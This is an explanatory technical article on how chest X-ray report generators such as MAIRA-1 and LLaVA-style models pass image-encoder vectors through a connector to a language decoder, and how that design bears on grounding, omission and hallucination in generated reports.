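# How image embeddings are fed to a language decoder to generate reports, and what this means for grounding and hallucination

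## Language decoders, image encoders and the meaning of hallucination

Automatic report generation produces text from an image, such as the findings a radiologist would dictate for a chest X-ray. A common design joins two networks. The vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), usually one for each small square of the image. The language decoder, the type of network behind chatbots, writes the text one piece at a time. Between them, a small trained module called the connector converts the encoder's vectors to the size the decoder uses for words. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, form a visual prefix that comes before the text in the decoder's input.

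Such systems write fluent radiology prose, but they sometimes report findings that are not in the image, which is usually called hallucination. Explaining its causes requires some knowledge of the image encoder, the language decoder and the reports used to train them.

### The findings section of a chest X-ray report

The findings section records what the radiologist observed about the lungs, heart and bones, any fluid or air around the lungs, and any tubes or wires. The conclusion goes in a separate section, the impression. In *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out that reports leave out much of the visual detail and often state that a finding is absent. In MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their reports, the phrase "No cardiopulmonary process" is frequently used to describe an entire healthy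 chest. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note that reports often omit medical devices or mention them only sparsely, without saying where a tube's tip lies.

The text can also include more than the image shows. An examination often includes a frontal and a side view but only one report, and many of the reported findings are not clearly visible from the side. Training a decoder on the side view with that report would reward it for writing findings that its image does not show.

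### Tokens and next-token prediction

A decoder works on tokens, which are mostly fragments of words. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give "ing" and "pre" as typical examples; common words often have their own token, and the vocabulary includes single characters so that any word can be written. Each token has a number, and the embedding table holds one learned vector per number. To embed a token, the decoder looks up its vector and, in the basic design, adds another vector that encodes its position. Without position information, the network would treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

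On the input side, the embedding table is the only part of the decoder that is specific to words. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on vectors, so a vector from another source, such as an image encoder, can take a place in the sequence if it is the same length as the word vectors.

The decoder assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, writes the probability of a whole text as a product, P(x₁, …, xₘ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), in which each factor depends on all the tokens before it. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, adds the visual tokens v to the condition, so that each factor becomes P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, v). At each step the decoder computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. The program picks the most likely token or draws one at random according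 to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. It never revises earlier tokens, so a false word early in a report stays in the context for every word after it.

Training raises the probability the decoder assigns to the token that actually came next. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) explains that the loss adds up the errors at every position in the text. It does not directly measure whether a sentence matches the image, so the image reduces the loss only by making the radiologist's next word easier to predict.

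### Self-attention in a three-token example

Take the words "no pleural effusion" (a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung) and pretend that each is one token. Every layer of the decoder multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Stack these as the rows of matrices Q, K and V. Self-attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, is then

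softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and a high score means that one token should draw heavily on the other. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with vector length. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplication by V takes the weighted average of the values.

Before the softmax, the decoder sets every score that links a token to a later one to −∞, which makes the weight zero. This is the causal mask. Now suppose that d is 4 and that the query for "effusion" has dot products of 4, 0 and 2 with the keys of "no", "pleural" and "effusion". Division by √4 leaves 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. With equal scores invented for the middle row, the full set of weights looks like this:

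| Token being updated | weight on "no" | weight on "pleural" | weight on "effusion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "pleural" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "effusion" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The layer adds the weighted average to the vector at each position. The vector at "effusion" now includes information about the negation, and the model uses that vector to predict the next word. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight.

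A feed-forward layer comes next: FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. It transforms each position by itself and moves nothing between positions. So in a decoder with a visual prefix, attention is the only route from an image vector to a word. (Cross-attention designs, the main alternative, keep the image out of the sequence and add separate layers to read it.)

The mask also saves computation. The keys and values for "no pleural effusion" cannot depend on what follows, so they stay the same when the decoder appends "or". The decoder keeps them in a key-value cache and computes a new query, key and value only for the new token. *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025) divides generation into a prefill phase, which processes the whole prompt in one pass, and a decoding phase, which produces the output token by token. If the image is at the front of the prompt, all the decoder's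 vectors at the image positions are therefore fixed before it generates the first word of the report. Later words can change only how much weight those vectors receive.

### How a vision transformer turns an image into vectors

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied nearly the same architecture to images. Their vision transformer cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and adds a position vector. The sequence then passes through layers of self-attention with no causal mask, so each patch can attend to all the others. An extra "class" vector at the front of the sequence summarizes the whole image.

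*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) gives typical numbers for a chest X-ray. Its encoder, a version of RAD-DINO, splits a 518 × 518 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 37 × 37 = 1,369 patch vectors. The developers discard the class vector.

After many layers of attention, the vector at a given grid position contains information from the whole image, though ideally it would describe only that part of the chest. How local it stays depends on training. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tracked this in an encoder with 7 billion parameters. The encoder's accuracy at classifying whole images rose throughout training. Its accuracy at segmentation, which means labelling each pixel and so relies on the patch vectors to show where things are, started to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. Adding a loss that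 ties the pattern of similarities between patches to the pattern in an earlier copy of the network repaired the decline.

Fine detail can also be lost before encoding, when software shrinks the film to 518 pixels. Pérez-García and colleagues' encoder had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of only 13.4 out of 100 for rib fractures. They attribute this mainly to the shortage of positive examples, which made up under 2% of the images, and to the small size of the fractures, which might need a much higher resolution.

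### Encoders trained on captions and encoders trained on images alone

The information an encoder keeps depends on what its training rewarded. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which reduces its input to a single vector. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. The researchers first tried to predict the exact words of the captions, but dropped this approach because the model learned much more slowly. SigLIP, a later relative, is trained to classify each image-text pairing separately as a match or not.

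The DINO family is trained without text. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The student sees a crop of an image, or an image with some patches masked, while the teacher sees a fuller view. The masked version compares the two outputs patch by patch, so it trains patch vectors directly, whereas CLIP trains them only through the summary vector.

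Pérez-García and colleagues argue that text provides poor supervision for training X-ray encoders. If the same stock phrase describes many different healthy chests, training an encoder to match the images to that phrase encourages it to discard the differences between them. They trained RAD-DINO on 838,000 X-rays without reports and compared it with caption-trained medical encoders. A simple classifier using RAD-DINO's features identified the patient's sex, which reports do not routinely mention, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for BiomedCLIP and 75.1% for BioViL-T. They then generated findings sections with the same decoder and connector design, changing only the encoder. On a 0 to 100 score for agreement with the radiologist's report over 14 findings, RAD-DINO reached 31.9 and BioViL-T, the best caption-trained encoder, reached 28.4. DINOv2, a general-purpose image-only encoder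 that had not been adapted to X-rays, scored 18.6, so training without text is not enough by itself. The comparison is also uneven because RAD-DINO supplied 1,369 vectors per image and BioViL-T supplied 196.

Ilse and colleagues ran a fairer comparison and got a different result. They continued training RAD-DINO and MedImageInsight, a CLIP-style encoder, on the same collection of up to 3.5 million X-rays with equal computing time. The CLIP-style encoder did better on findings, with an average AUPRC of 52.8 against 50.4. RAD-DINO was much better at tracing tubes. Its outline error for nasogastric (feeding) tubes was 24.8 against 58.9, where lower is better. In generated reports, too, the CLIP-style encoder had the higher 14-finding score, while RAD-DINO was better at spotting misplaced lines and tubes. The two encoders still differed in architecture, so the training method may not explain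 all of this. But the pattern fits what radiologists write, since reports describe effusions and seldom describe tube tips. When Ilse and colleagues added labels for the presence of tubes to the CLIP-style training, the gap narrowed. The CLIP-style encoder also did better on findings with only 289 vectors per image, so more visual tokens do not automatically mean better reports.

The division between the families is fading. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) combines the yes-or-no matching with a captioning task and, for the last fifth of training, adds self-distillation and masked prediction in the style of DINO.

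### Grounding, hallucination, omission and language prior

Suppose a film shows a small left pleural effusion and a feeding tube with its tip too high, but no pacemaker and no pneumothorax (air around the lung). The decoder receives only this film.

A statement is grounded when it depends on the image content that supports it. For example, "There is a small left pleural effusion" is grounded if the model wrote it because of the fluid on this film and would have written something different without the fluid. Grounding can also mean the task of finding the image region that a phrase refers to, which is how Vo defines it. In radiology, "grounded reporting" usually means that the system outputs a location with each finding. A box on the image makes a finding easier to check, though the box can also be wrong.

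Hallucination is content that the image does not support, such as "A pacemaker is in place" when the film shows no pacemaker. The sentence "The effusion has grown since the last examination" is harder to classify. A single film cannot support it, but the two films together might if the system had also received the earlier one. Studies define hallucination differently, so a hallucination rate means little without the study's definition.

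An omission is something that the image shows and the report should mention but doesn't. The report "Small left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." may be entirely true, but it misses the tube, which is probably the most urgent thing on the film. If the report also said "No lines or tubes", the omission would become a false statement, and a scoring scheme could reasonably count it as either.

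The language prior is the probability that the decoder gives to a continuation from the text alone. "There is no pneumothorax" is true of this film, but the decoder might well have written it for a blank one. Of the frontal X-rays that Ilse and colleagues used to test findings, 2.6% had a pneumothorax according to their reports. A program that always printed this sentence would agree with the report about 97% of the time, but it would miss every pneumothorax. So a sentence can be correct without being grounded in the image, and accuracy on common findings is weak evidence that a decoder is using the image.

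### Missing evidence or unused evidence

Suppose the system's report leaves out the misplaced tube. The evidence may be missing from the visual tokens because resizing blurred the tip, the encoder's training did not reward preserving tubes, or the connector lost the information. Or the evidence may be present somewhere in those 1,369 vectors, and the decoder may give it too little weight against a language prior that favours reports without a misplaced tube. Similarly, the system may invent a pacemaker because the tokens failed to show that the chest was free of devices, or because the decoder overrode them. Both faults could occur in one system, or even in one sentence. The central question about hallucination in such systems is whether the evidence was missing or the decoder underweighted it. A sharper encoder would help with missing evidence but might do nothing for evidence that the decoder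 already underweights.

Visual tokens can carry image information in a form that does not resemble words, so comparing them with word embeddings can miss it. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, compared visual tokens at the decoder's input with every entry in the embedding table. The nearest words were unrelated to the picture, and the similarities were low, around 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. At the decoder's output, the same positions often produced fitting words, such as "tail" and "belly" for the parts of a cat. To find out whether information about a tube tip has reached the decoder, researchers have to train a model to detect it in the tokens, or alter the tokens and see whether the report changes.

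## How a visual prefix is built, trained and decoded

MAIRA-1 is a good system to trace from film to report because it changes little in the widely copied design of LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5. *MAIRA-1* (Hyland, Bannur and colleagues, 2023) kept its layout but replaced its image encoder with RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder. The language decoder, Vicuna-7B, has 7 billion weights and writes the findings section for one frontal film. If the referring doctor gave a reason for the examination, called the indication, the decoder also receives it as text.

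### From the film to the decoder's input

Suppose a film measures 2,500 × 3,000 pixels and shows a small left pleural effusion. The software shrinks it until the shorter side is 518 pixels and the longer side is 622, then keeps the central square, cutting about 52 pixels from the top and 52 from the bottom. A correctly placed feeding tube ends in the stomach, low on the film, so the crop could remove its tip.

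RAD-DINO turns the square into its 37 × 37 grid of 1,369 patch vectors, each with 768 numbers. Vicuna's word vectors have 4,096 numbers. The connector converts each patch vector vᵢ separately, using the same weights for every patch:

pᵢ = proj(vᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

In the first LLaVA (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), proj was a single matrix. In LLaVA-1.5 it has two layers and in MAIRA-1 it has four, with a nonlinear function between layers. Proj processes each patch's vector separately, so a visual token contains information about a neighbouring patch only if the encoder put it there. Proj also keeps the number of vectors the same, while other connectors reduce it.

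The prompt is ordinary text with a placeholder where the image belongs. Hugging Face, whose open-source software library includes LLaVA, gives the placeholder its own number in the vocabulary, 32000. The software looks up the word vectors for the rest of the prompt and replaces the placeholder with all the visual tokens. In MAIRA-1 a system message s comes first, then the image, then an instruction u. The instruction asks the model to "provide a description of the findings in the radiology image" and quotes the indication. When the decoder predicts report token rₜ, its input is

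(s, p₁, …, pₙ, u, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

and the probability of the whole report is the product of the steps:

P(r | s, p, u) = ∏ₜ P(rₜ | s, p₁, …, pₙ, u, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

*CWCD* (Srivastava, Bhosale et al., 2026) gives essentially the same formula for current X-ray report generators, usually with the visual tokens first. Some newer designs also add visual features at deeper layers of the decoder (DeepStack-style injection), but the formula is still the same product over tokens.

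### How the connector learns without target words

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss,

L = −∑ₜ log P(rₜ | s, p₁, …, pₙ, u, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where t runs over the tokens of the radiologist's report. If the decoder gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30. During training the decoder's context is the radiologist's own wording up to each point, so a single pass covers the whole report. When the system is in use, the decoder's own output takes the place of that wording.

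The image and prompt positions add nothing to the loss L. Hugging Face's code skips any position labeled −100 when it computes the loss. Liu and colleagues include the answer's tokens and its end marker in the loss, so the model also learns where to stop.

No visual token, then, has a correct answer to match. The connector learns because the report tokens attend to the visual tokens, which makes L depend on every pᵢ. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each number inside the network would change the loss, working backwards from the output. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, write out the signal that reaches a prefix vector: the sum, over all the text tokens, of the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to that vector. Call the resulting gradient of the loss gᵢ = ∂L/∂pᵢ. For a connector with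 a single matrix W, where pᵢ = Wvᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W = ∑ᵢ gᵢvᵢᵀ

Every patch of every training film contributes one term to the update of the same connector matrix. The gradient passes through the decoder's layers even when the decoder's weights are frozen, so the connector can still learn.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the decoder has one attention layer with fixed attention weights, and that an error signal e arrives at the position that should predict "effusion". The signal passed back to patch i is aᵢW_Vᵀe, where aᵢ is the attention weight on that patch and W_V is the matrix that produces the values. A patch over the fluid with a weight of 0.20 therefore receives ten times the correction of a patch over the shoulder with a weight of 0.02. In a real decoder, the signal also flows through the queries and keys, which changes the attention weights.

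The size of e depends on how badly the decoder predicted the word. With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is that token's predicted probability minus 1. If the decoder gives "effusion" a probability of 0.2, the derivative is −0.8. After "There is no pleural effusion or", it may give "pneumothorax" 0.98 from the text alone, and the derivative is only −0.02. So the connector learns little from words that the decoder can already guess, such as the stock negatives that fill much of a normal chest report, even though these negatives are statements about the image.

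### Connector sizes in LLaVA-1.5 and MAIRA-1

LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels in 14-pixel patches. Each side has 336/14 = 24 patches, so the decoder receives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens, the number that *Imp* (2024), a paper on small models for phones, also gives. The first connector layer turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096, and the second keeps the length at 4,096:

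1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 = 20,971,520

The connector has about 21 million weights, 0.3% as many as the 7-billion-weight decoder. The 13-billion-weight version has longer word vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which adapts LLaVA-1.5 to a second language, describes the image as 576 vectors, each with 1,024 numbers before the connector and 5,120 after it.

The same sum for MAIRA-1's four layers is 768 × 4,096 + 3 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 53 million parameters. Hyland and colleagues list the same total, but when describing their method they give the inner layers a width of 1,024, which would make only about 7 million.

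Adding a second layer to the projector made a modest difference in LLaVA-1.5. Liu and colleagues measured a rise from 46.8 to 47.3 on GQA, a test with short answers about photographs, and from 26.3 to 27.8 on MM-Vet, which grades longer answers. The choice of encoder layer also matters a little. The first LLaVA scored 90.92% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, with features from just before CLIP's last layer, and 89.96% with features from the last layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last layer focuses more on the whole image and less on local detail.

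### Frozen, ClipCap and linear connectors

Visual prefixes are older than LLaVA. They grew out of prefix tuning, in which researchers steer a language model by training a few input vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. Those vectors are the same for every input, but Tsimpoukelli and colleagues made them depend on an image and called the result a visual prefix. Their system, Frozen, used a 7-billion-parameter decoder that had been trained only on text. They kept the decoder fixed and passed gradients back through it to train an image encoder from scratch on about three million captioned web images. The encoder reduced each image to one vector, and a linear layer turned that vector into two prefix vectors. Using two worked better than using one or four.

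Frozen could then answer questions about images, a task it had not been trained on. With no worked examples in the prompt, it got 29.5% right on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The researchers also tested a version with the decoder fine-tuned on the captions, which got 24.0%. They attribute the drop to the small amount of caption data compared with the text the decoder had learned from.

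A "blind" copy of Frozen, trained on blacked-out images, scored 26.2%, only 3.3 points below the real system. With four examples in the prompt, the gap was 4.9 points (38.2% against 33.3%). Most of Frozen's correct answers could therefore have come from the language prior. The small gap does not show that the decoder failed to use a good description of the image, because two vectors can capture little of a photograph.

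Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), in *ClipCap*, started from a trained CLIP encoder instead. CLIP summarizes the image in one vector, and their connector F expands it into k prefix vectors for GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller decoder than Vicuna:

p₁, …, pₖ = F(CLIP(x))

They used k = 10 vectors, which do not correspond to image patches. GPT-2 has no access to anything the single CLIP vector leaves out. The researchers compared two connectors, a small feed-forward network and a transformer, each with a frozen and a fine-tuned GPT-2. The scores below are CIDEr, which rewards overlap with human captions and gives more weight to informative words.

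| Connector | GPT-2 | Trained weights | COCO | Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | frozen | 43 million | 113.1 | 71.8 |
| Feed-forward | fine-tuned | 156 million | 108.4 | 87.3 |
| Transformer | fine-tuned | 167 million | 109.8 | – |
| Feed-forward | frozen | 32 million | 92.4 | – |

On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the frozen decoder did best, but only with the transformer connector. Fine-tuning did clearly better on Conceptual Captions, whose captions come from the web and vary more in style. On nocaps, which includes objects missing from the training captions, the two main versions both scored about 66. Mokady and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps most when the target text has a distinctive style, and radiology prose has one.

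When GPT-2 is frozen, the prefix has to steer it towards the right style as well as describe the image. Much of the prefix was the same across images. Longer prefixes improved captions for new images when GPT-2 was frozen, but led to overfitting when it was fine-tuned.

ClipCap's mistakes include examples of both missing and unused evidence. It failed to mention a bicycle beside a train, which the researchers attribute to CLIP not detecting the bicycle. For a picture of a bedroom, the fine-tuned version wrote that the property was on the market for £1. The price is very unlikely to have come from CLIP, and the phrase is typical of the property advertisements in the fine-tuned version's training data.

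In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained only one linear layer between a frozen image encoder and GPT-J, a frozen decoder with 6 billion weights. CLIP, trained on captioned images, reached a CIDEr score of 54.9 on COCO; NF-ResNet-50, trained to sort images into named classes, reached 36.2; and BEIT, trained on images without labels, reached 22.3. An untrained encoder scored about 5, so even BEIT's features carried information that a linear layer could pass to the decoder. A BEIT that had also learned to classify images scored 51.0. The comparison is not fully controlled, since CLIP supplied 144 vectors per image, BEIT 196 and NF-ResNet-50 only two.

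Captions of animal photographs named the right animal 59% of the time when written from CLIP's features and 13% of the time when written from BEIT's. When BEIT's captions were wrong, they usually named a similar animal, such as a rabbit instead of a squirrel. Simple classifiers trained directly on BEIT's features also tended to do worse on fine categories than those trained on the other two encoders' features. At least some of the information needed to tell similar animals apart was therefore missing from BEIT's features before they reached the connector, and a better decoder could not have restored it.

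On VQA2, with four examples in the prompt, the BEIT version answered 31.7% of questions correctly, while GPT-J with no image answered 37.0%, so an uninformative prefix was worse than none. Merullo and colleagues also warn that a correct caption can mislead readers about what information passed through the connector. Once the decoder has written "the beach", it may add a sandcastle because sandcastles often follow beaches in text. If the photograph contains one, the caption looks grounded. The same could happen with "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) and "pulmonary oedema" (fluid in the lungs), which often appear in the same report.

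### LLaVA's two training stages and MAIRA-1's single stage

In LLaVA's first stage, Liu and colleagues trained only the connector, using 595,000 captioned images. Each prompt was a request to describe the image briefly, and the caption was the answer. They compare this stage to training an image tokenizer that suits the frozen decoder. In the second stage, they trained the connector and decoder together on 158,000 conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning exercises. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages.

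LLaVA-1.5 keeps both stages. The first uses 558,000 image-text pairs, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.001. The second uses 665,000 examples, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002, which is fifty times smaller. These smaller updates limit how far the decoder drifts from what it learned from text. Each stage goes through its data once, and on eight A100 processors the two stages take about 6 and 20 hours. Researchers still use this recipe as a baseline. *ViCA* (2026), which tests a form of cross-attention, reuses its data and settings. *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) replaces only the first stage with one designed to align individual patches.

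The evidence that the first stage is necessary is mixed. When Liu and colleagues skipped it and trained directly on ScienceQA, accuracy fell from 90.92% to 85.81%. But skipping it also meant training without the 595,000 captioned images, so the drop might come from having less data rather than from training everything at once.

Hyland and colleagues trained MAIRA-1 in one stage, starting with a randomly initialized connector and training it together with the decoder while RAD-DINO stayed frozen. They used 146,909 films with their reports and added 131,558 reports that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased. They trained for three epochs at LLaVA-1.5's second-stage learning rate.

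They also tested a separate first stage, using a CLIP encoder. They trained the connector on the findings task with the decoder frozen, then trained both together as usual. This worked worse than starting from a random connector. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported findings that are right with the share of true findings that the report includes, averaged 24.0 across 14 types of finding with the pretrained connector and 29.4 with the random one. This first stage used no new data. Starting from the fully trained LLaVA-1.5, which had been trained on more than a million general examples, gave an average F1 of 29.6 and better results on several other measures. These results suggest that the benefit of LLaVA's first stage comes mostly from its extra images, though none of these studies directly separated the effect of the extra images from that of the stage itself.

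Neither recipe checks that the image shows what the target text describes. A text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's second-stage answers from captions and object positions, without the images. Liu and colleagues argue that a few errors in such data do little harm, but that if the text routinely describes details too fine for the encoder's resolution, the model "*learns* to hallucinate", because training still pushes the decoder to write them. They report much less hallucination in detailed descriptions after raising the resolution to 448 pixels. Their scores on POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether objects are present, rose by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, but POPE does not test long descriptions. The argument is stronger for X-ray reports, because a radiologist may be working from the full-resolution film, a side view and an earlier examination.

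### Writing the report one token at a time

The system processes the whole prompt once, before the first word of the report, and the visual part of the key-value cache this produces is large. Each of Vicuna-7B's 32 layers stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers per token, so 1,369 visual tokens take up 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 1,369, or about 359 million numbers. At the 32-bit precision that Hyland and colleagues use, that is 1.4 gigabytes.

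Every vector also needs a position. The visual tokens take the next numbers in the sequence, row by row. If the system message has 40 tokens, numbered 0 to 39, the image occupies positions 40 to 1,408 and the instruction starts at 1,409. Horizontally adjacent patches are one position apart, and vertically adjacent patches are 37 apart. When the grid is fixed, the decoder can learn this spacing from the training films. For a version of LLaVA-1.5 that accepts images of different shapes, Liu and colleagues add a special token to mark the end of each row. Frozen's decoder encodes the distance between positions instead of their absolute numbers, so an image can also appear later in a prompt.

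A program can take the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding), draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), or keep several partial texts and extend those with the highest total probability (beam search). Suppose that a report can start with "No" (0.55) or "Small" (0.45), and that "effusion" is the most likely next word after either, with a probability of 0.5 after "No" and 0.9 after "Small". Greedy decoding writes "No effusion", with a total probability of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. A beam search that keeps two candidates finds "Small effusion", at 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. Sampling starts with "No" on 55% of runs and "Small" on the rest, so the same film can get contradictory reports.

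None of these decoding rules checks the text against the image again. Beam search finds text with a higher probability under the model, but a strong language prior can make a false sentence very probable. Liu and colleagues evaluate LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding so that others can reproduce the results, while Mokady and colleagues allow either greedy decoding or beam search.

MAIRA-1 stops after 150 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues note that a full findings section can exceed 200 tokens, so some omissions may occur simply because the report reached the limit.

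### Why the visual tokens cannot attend to the question

The causal mask gives every later position a weight of zero. In MAIRA-1's order, this leaves the following connections:

| Vectors being updated | System message | Image | Instruction | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | yes | earlier patches | no | no |
| Instruction | yes | yes | earlier words | no |
| Report | yes | yes | yes | earlier words |

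In the decoder's first layer, the vectors at the image positions depend only on the system message and the image. Each later layer computes its image vectors from the previous layer's, so they cannot depend on the instruction either. For a given image, these vectors are identical whether a doctor asks about a pneumothorax or a feeding tube. The instruction can change only how much later words attend to each vector.

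Putting the question before the image lets the image vectors draw on the question, but *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) points out that the question's vectors can then no longer draw on the image. The answer can attend to both in either order because it comes last. To fix this, the paper changes the mask so that image tokens can attend to the text after them. Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA on both orders, placing the image before or after the first question at random. The one-way attention between image and question probably matters less for report generation than for question answering, since the request is nearly the same for every film and only the indication varies.

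The causal mask also applies within the image, so the top-left patch, which comes first, cannot attend to any other patch, while the bottom-right patch can attend to all of them. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) points out that this conflicts with the encoder, where patches exchange information in both directions.

The decoder continues to process the image vectors after it receives them. Kim and colleagues trained LLaVA models in which the visual tokens could not attend to any other position inside the decoder, although the text could still attend to them. The average score on two tests that depend heavily on the image fell from 39.3 to 24.9 with a 3-billion-weight decoder, and from 45.0 to 40.8 with a 7-billion-weight decoder. Information in the visual tokens at the input may therefore need further processing inside the decoder before the decoder can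 use it to generate text.

### MAIRA-1's results

Hyland and colleagues built MAIRA-1 in steps from a LLaVA-1.5 layout and tested it on 2,461 films from MIMIC-CXR. An automatic labeller extracted the 14 types of finding from both the generated report and the radiologist's, and the last column gives the average F1 score.

| Version | Visual tokens | Connector layers | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
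| CLIP encoder | 576 | 2 | 29.4 |
| RAD-DINO encoder | 1,369 | 2 | 33.4 |
| Larger connector | 1,369 | 4 | 36.6 |
| Paraphrased reports added | 1,369 | 4 | 38.6 |

Changing the encoder also raised the resolution and more than doubled the number of tokens, so the table does not show which of these changes helped. The larger connector added 3.2 points with the same image features. The two-layer version had evidently failed to pass on some usable information, or had passed it on in a form that was harder for the decoder to use.

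The final score is close to the 39.8 of Med-PaLM M, a much larger Google model with 84 billion weights. MAIRA-1 also had the best RadCliQ score up to then, 3.10 against 3.28. RadCliQ estimates how many errors a radiologist would find, so lower is better. The earlier systems were tested on different films, so small differences mean little.

F1 scores varied widely between findings. They were 84.5 for tubes, wires and other devices, 68.9 for pleural effusion and 18.3 for pneumonia. For pneumothorax, MAIRA-1 found about half of the 55 cases, and only a third of the pneumothoraces it reported were in the radiologist's report. When it did not report a pneumothorax, it was right 98.9% of the time. Hyland and colleagues consider this useful in intensive care, where doctors order a film to rule one out. But a model that never reported a pneumothorax would be right 97.8% of the time on these films.

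Generated reports were much closer to the radiologist's wording when the film came with an indication. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words in common, was 32.7 with an indication and 23.6 without. The average F1 score differed much less, at 39.1 with an indication and 36.9 without, and its confidence intervals overlap. The two groups contain different patients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the indication, but the indication seems to have helped more with what to mention and how to phrase it than with detecting findings.

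Two kinds of hallucination arise because the design leaves necessary evidence out of the encoder's input. MAIRA-1 described oedema as "new compared to the prior study" although it never receives an earlier film. Its training reports are full of such comparisons, and it was trained to imitate them. Its successor, MAIRA-2, takes the earlier film as an input. MAIRA-1 also wrote that a breathing tube ended 5 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, when the radiologist had measured 6 cm. The system has no information about the physical scale of the film, so it can only estimate the distance from typical films and reports.

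The report with the wrong tube measurement also stated that the lungs were clear, but the radiologist had noted a mild partial collapse of the lung behind the heart. The collapse was on the film MAIRA-1 received. The visual tokens may have lost this finding, or the decoder may have generated a very common phrase despite the information in them. The finished report would look the same in either case.

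## Theory of what a visual prefix can and cannot guarantee

A decoder can miss a finding because it misread the film, or because it read the film correctly but the evidence was too weak to make the finding likely. The decoder's probabilities can help distinguish these cases.

### Language prior plus image evidence

Let v be the image, h the text so far (the prompt and the report's earlier words) and y a possible next statement. The joint probability of y and v, given h, factors in two ways:

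p(y | v, h) p(v | h) = p(v | y, h) p(y | h)

Dividing by p(v | h) and taking logarithms gives

log p(y | v, h) = log p(y | h) + log [p(v | y, h) / p(v | h)]

The term log p(y | h) is the language prior. The last term is the image evidence, which compares how probable this film is when y is true with how probable it is overall. It is zero when the film has no bearing on y.

Suppose the prior probability of an effusion is 0.05, and the film is ten times as probable with an effusion as without one. The prior odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by ten gives posterior odds of 10 to 19, or a probability of 10/29 (about 0.34).

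| Statement | Prior | Multiplied by | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "effusion" | 0.05 | 6.9 | 0.34 |
| "no effusion" | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The multiplier is 6.9 rather than 10 because the formula compares the film with the average over both cases. Greedy decoding still writes "no effusion", and would switch only if the evidence were more than 19 times as likely with an effusion as without one.

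Greedy decoding omits the effusion because its absence is more probable, not because the decoder failed to read the image. If the decoder is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies, about 34 of every 100 such films show an effusion. Greedy decoding misses all 34, but no other rule gets more films right with the same information. Sampling would write "effusion" for about 34 of the films at random and be right about 55% of the time instead of 66%.

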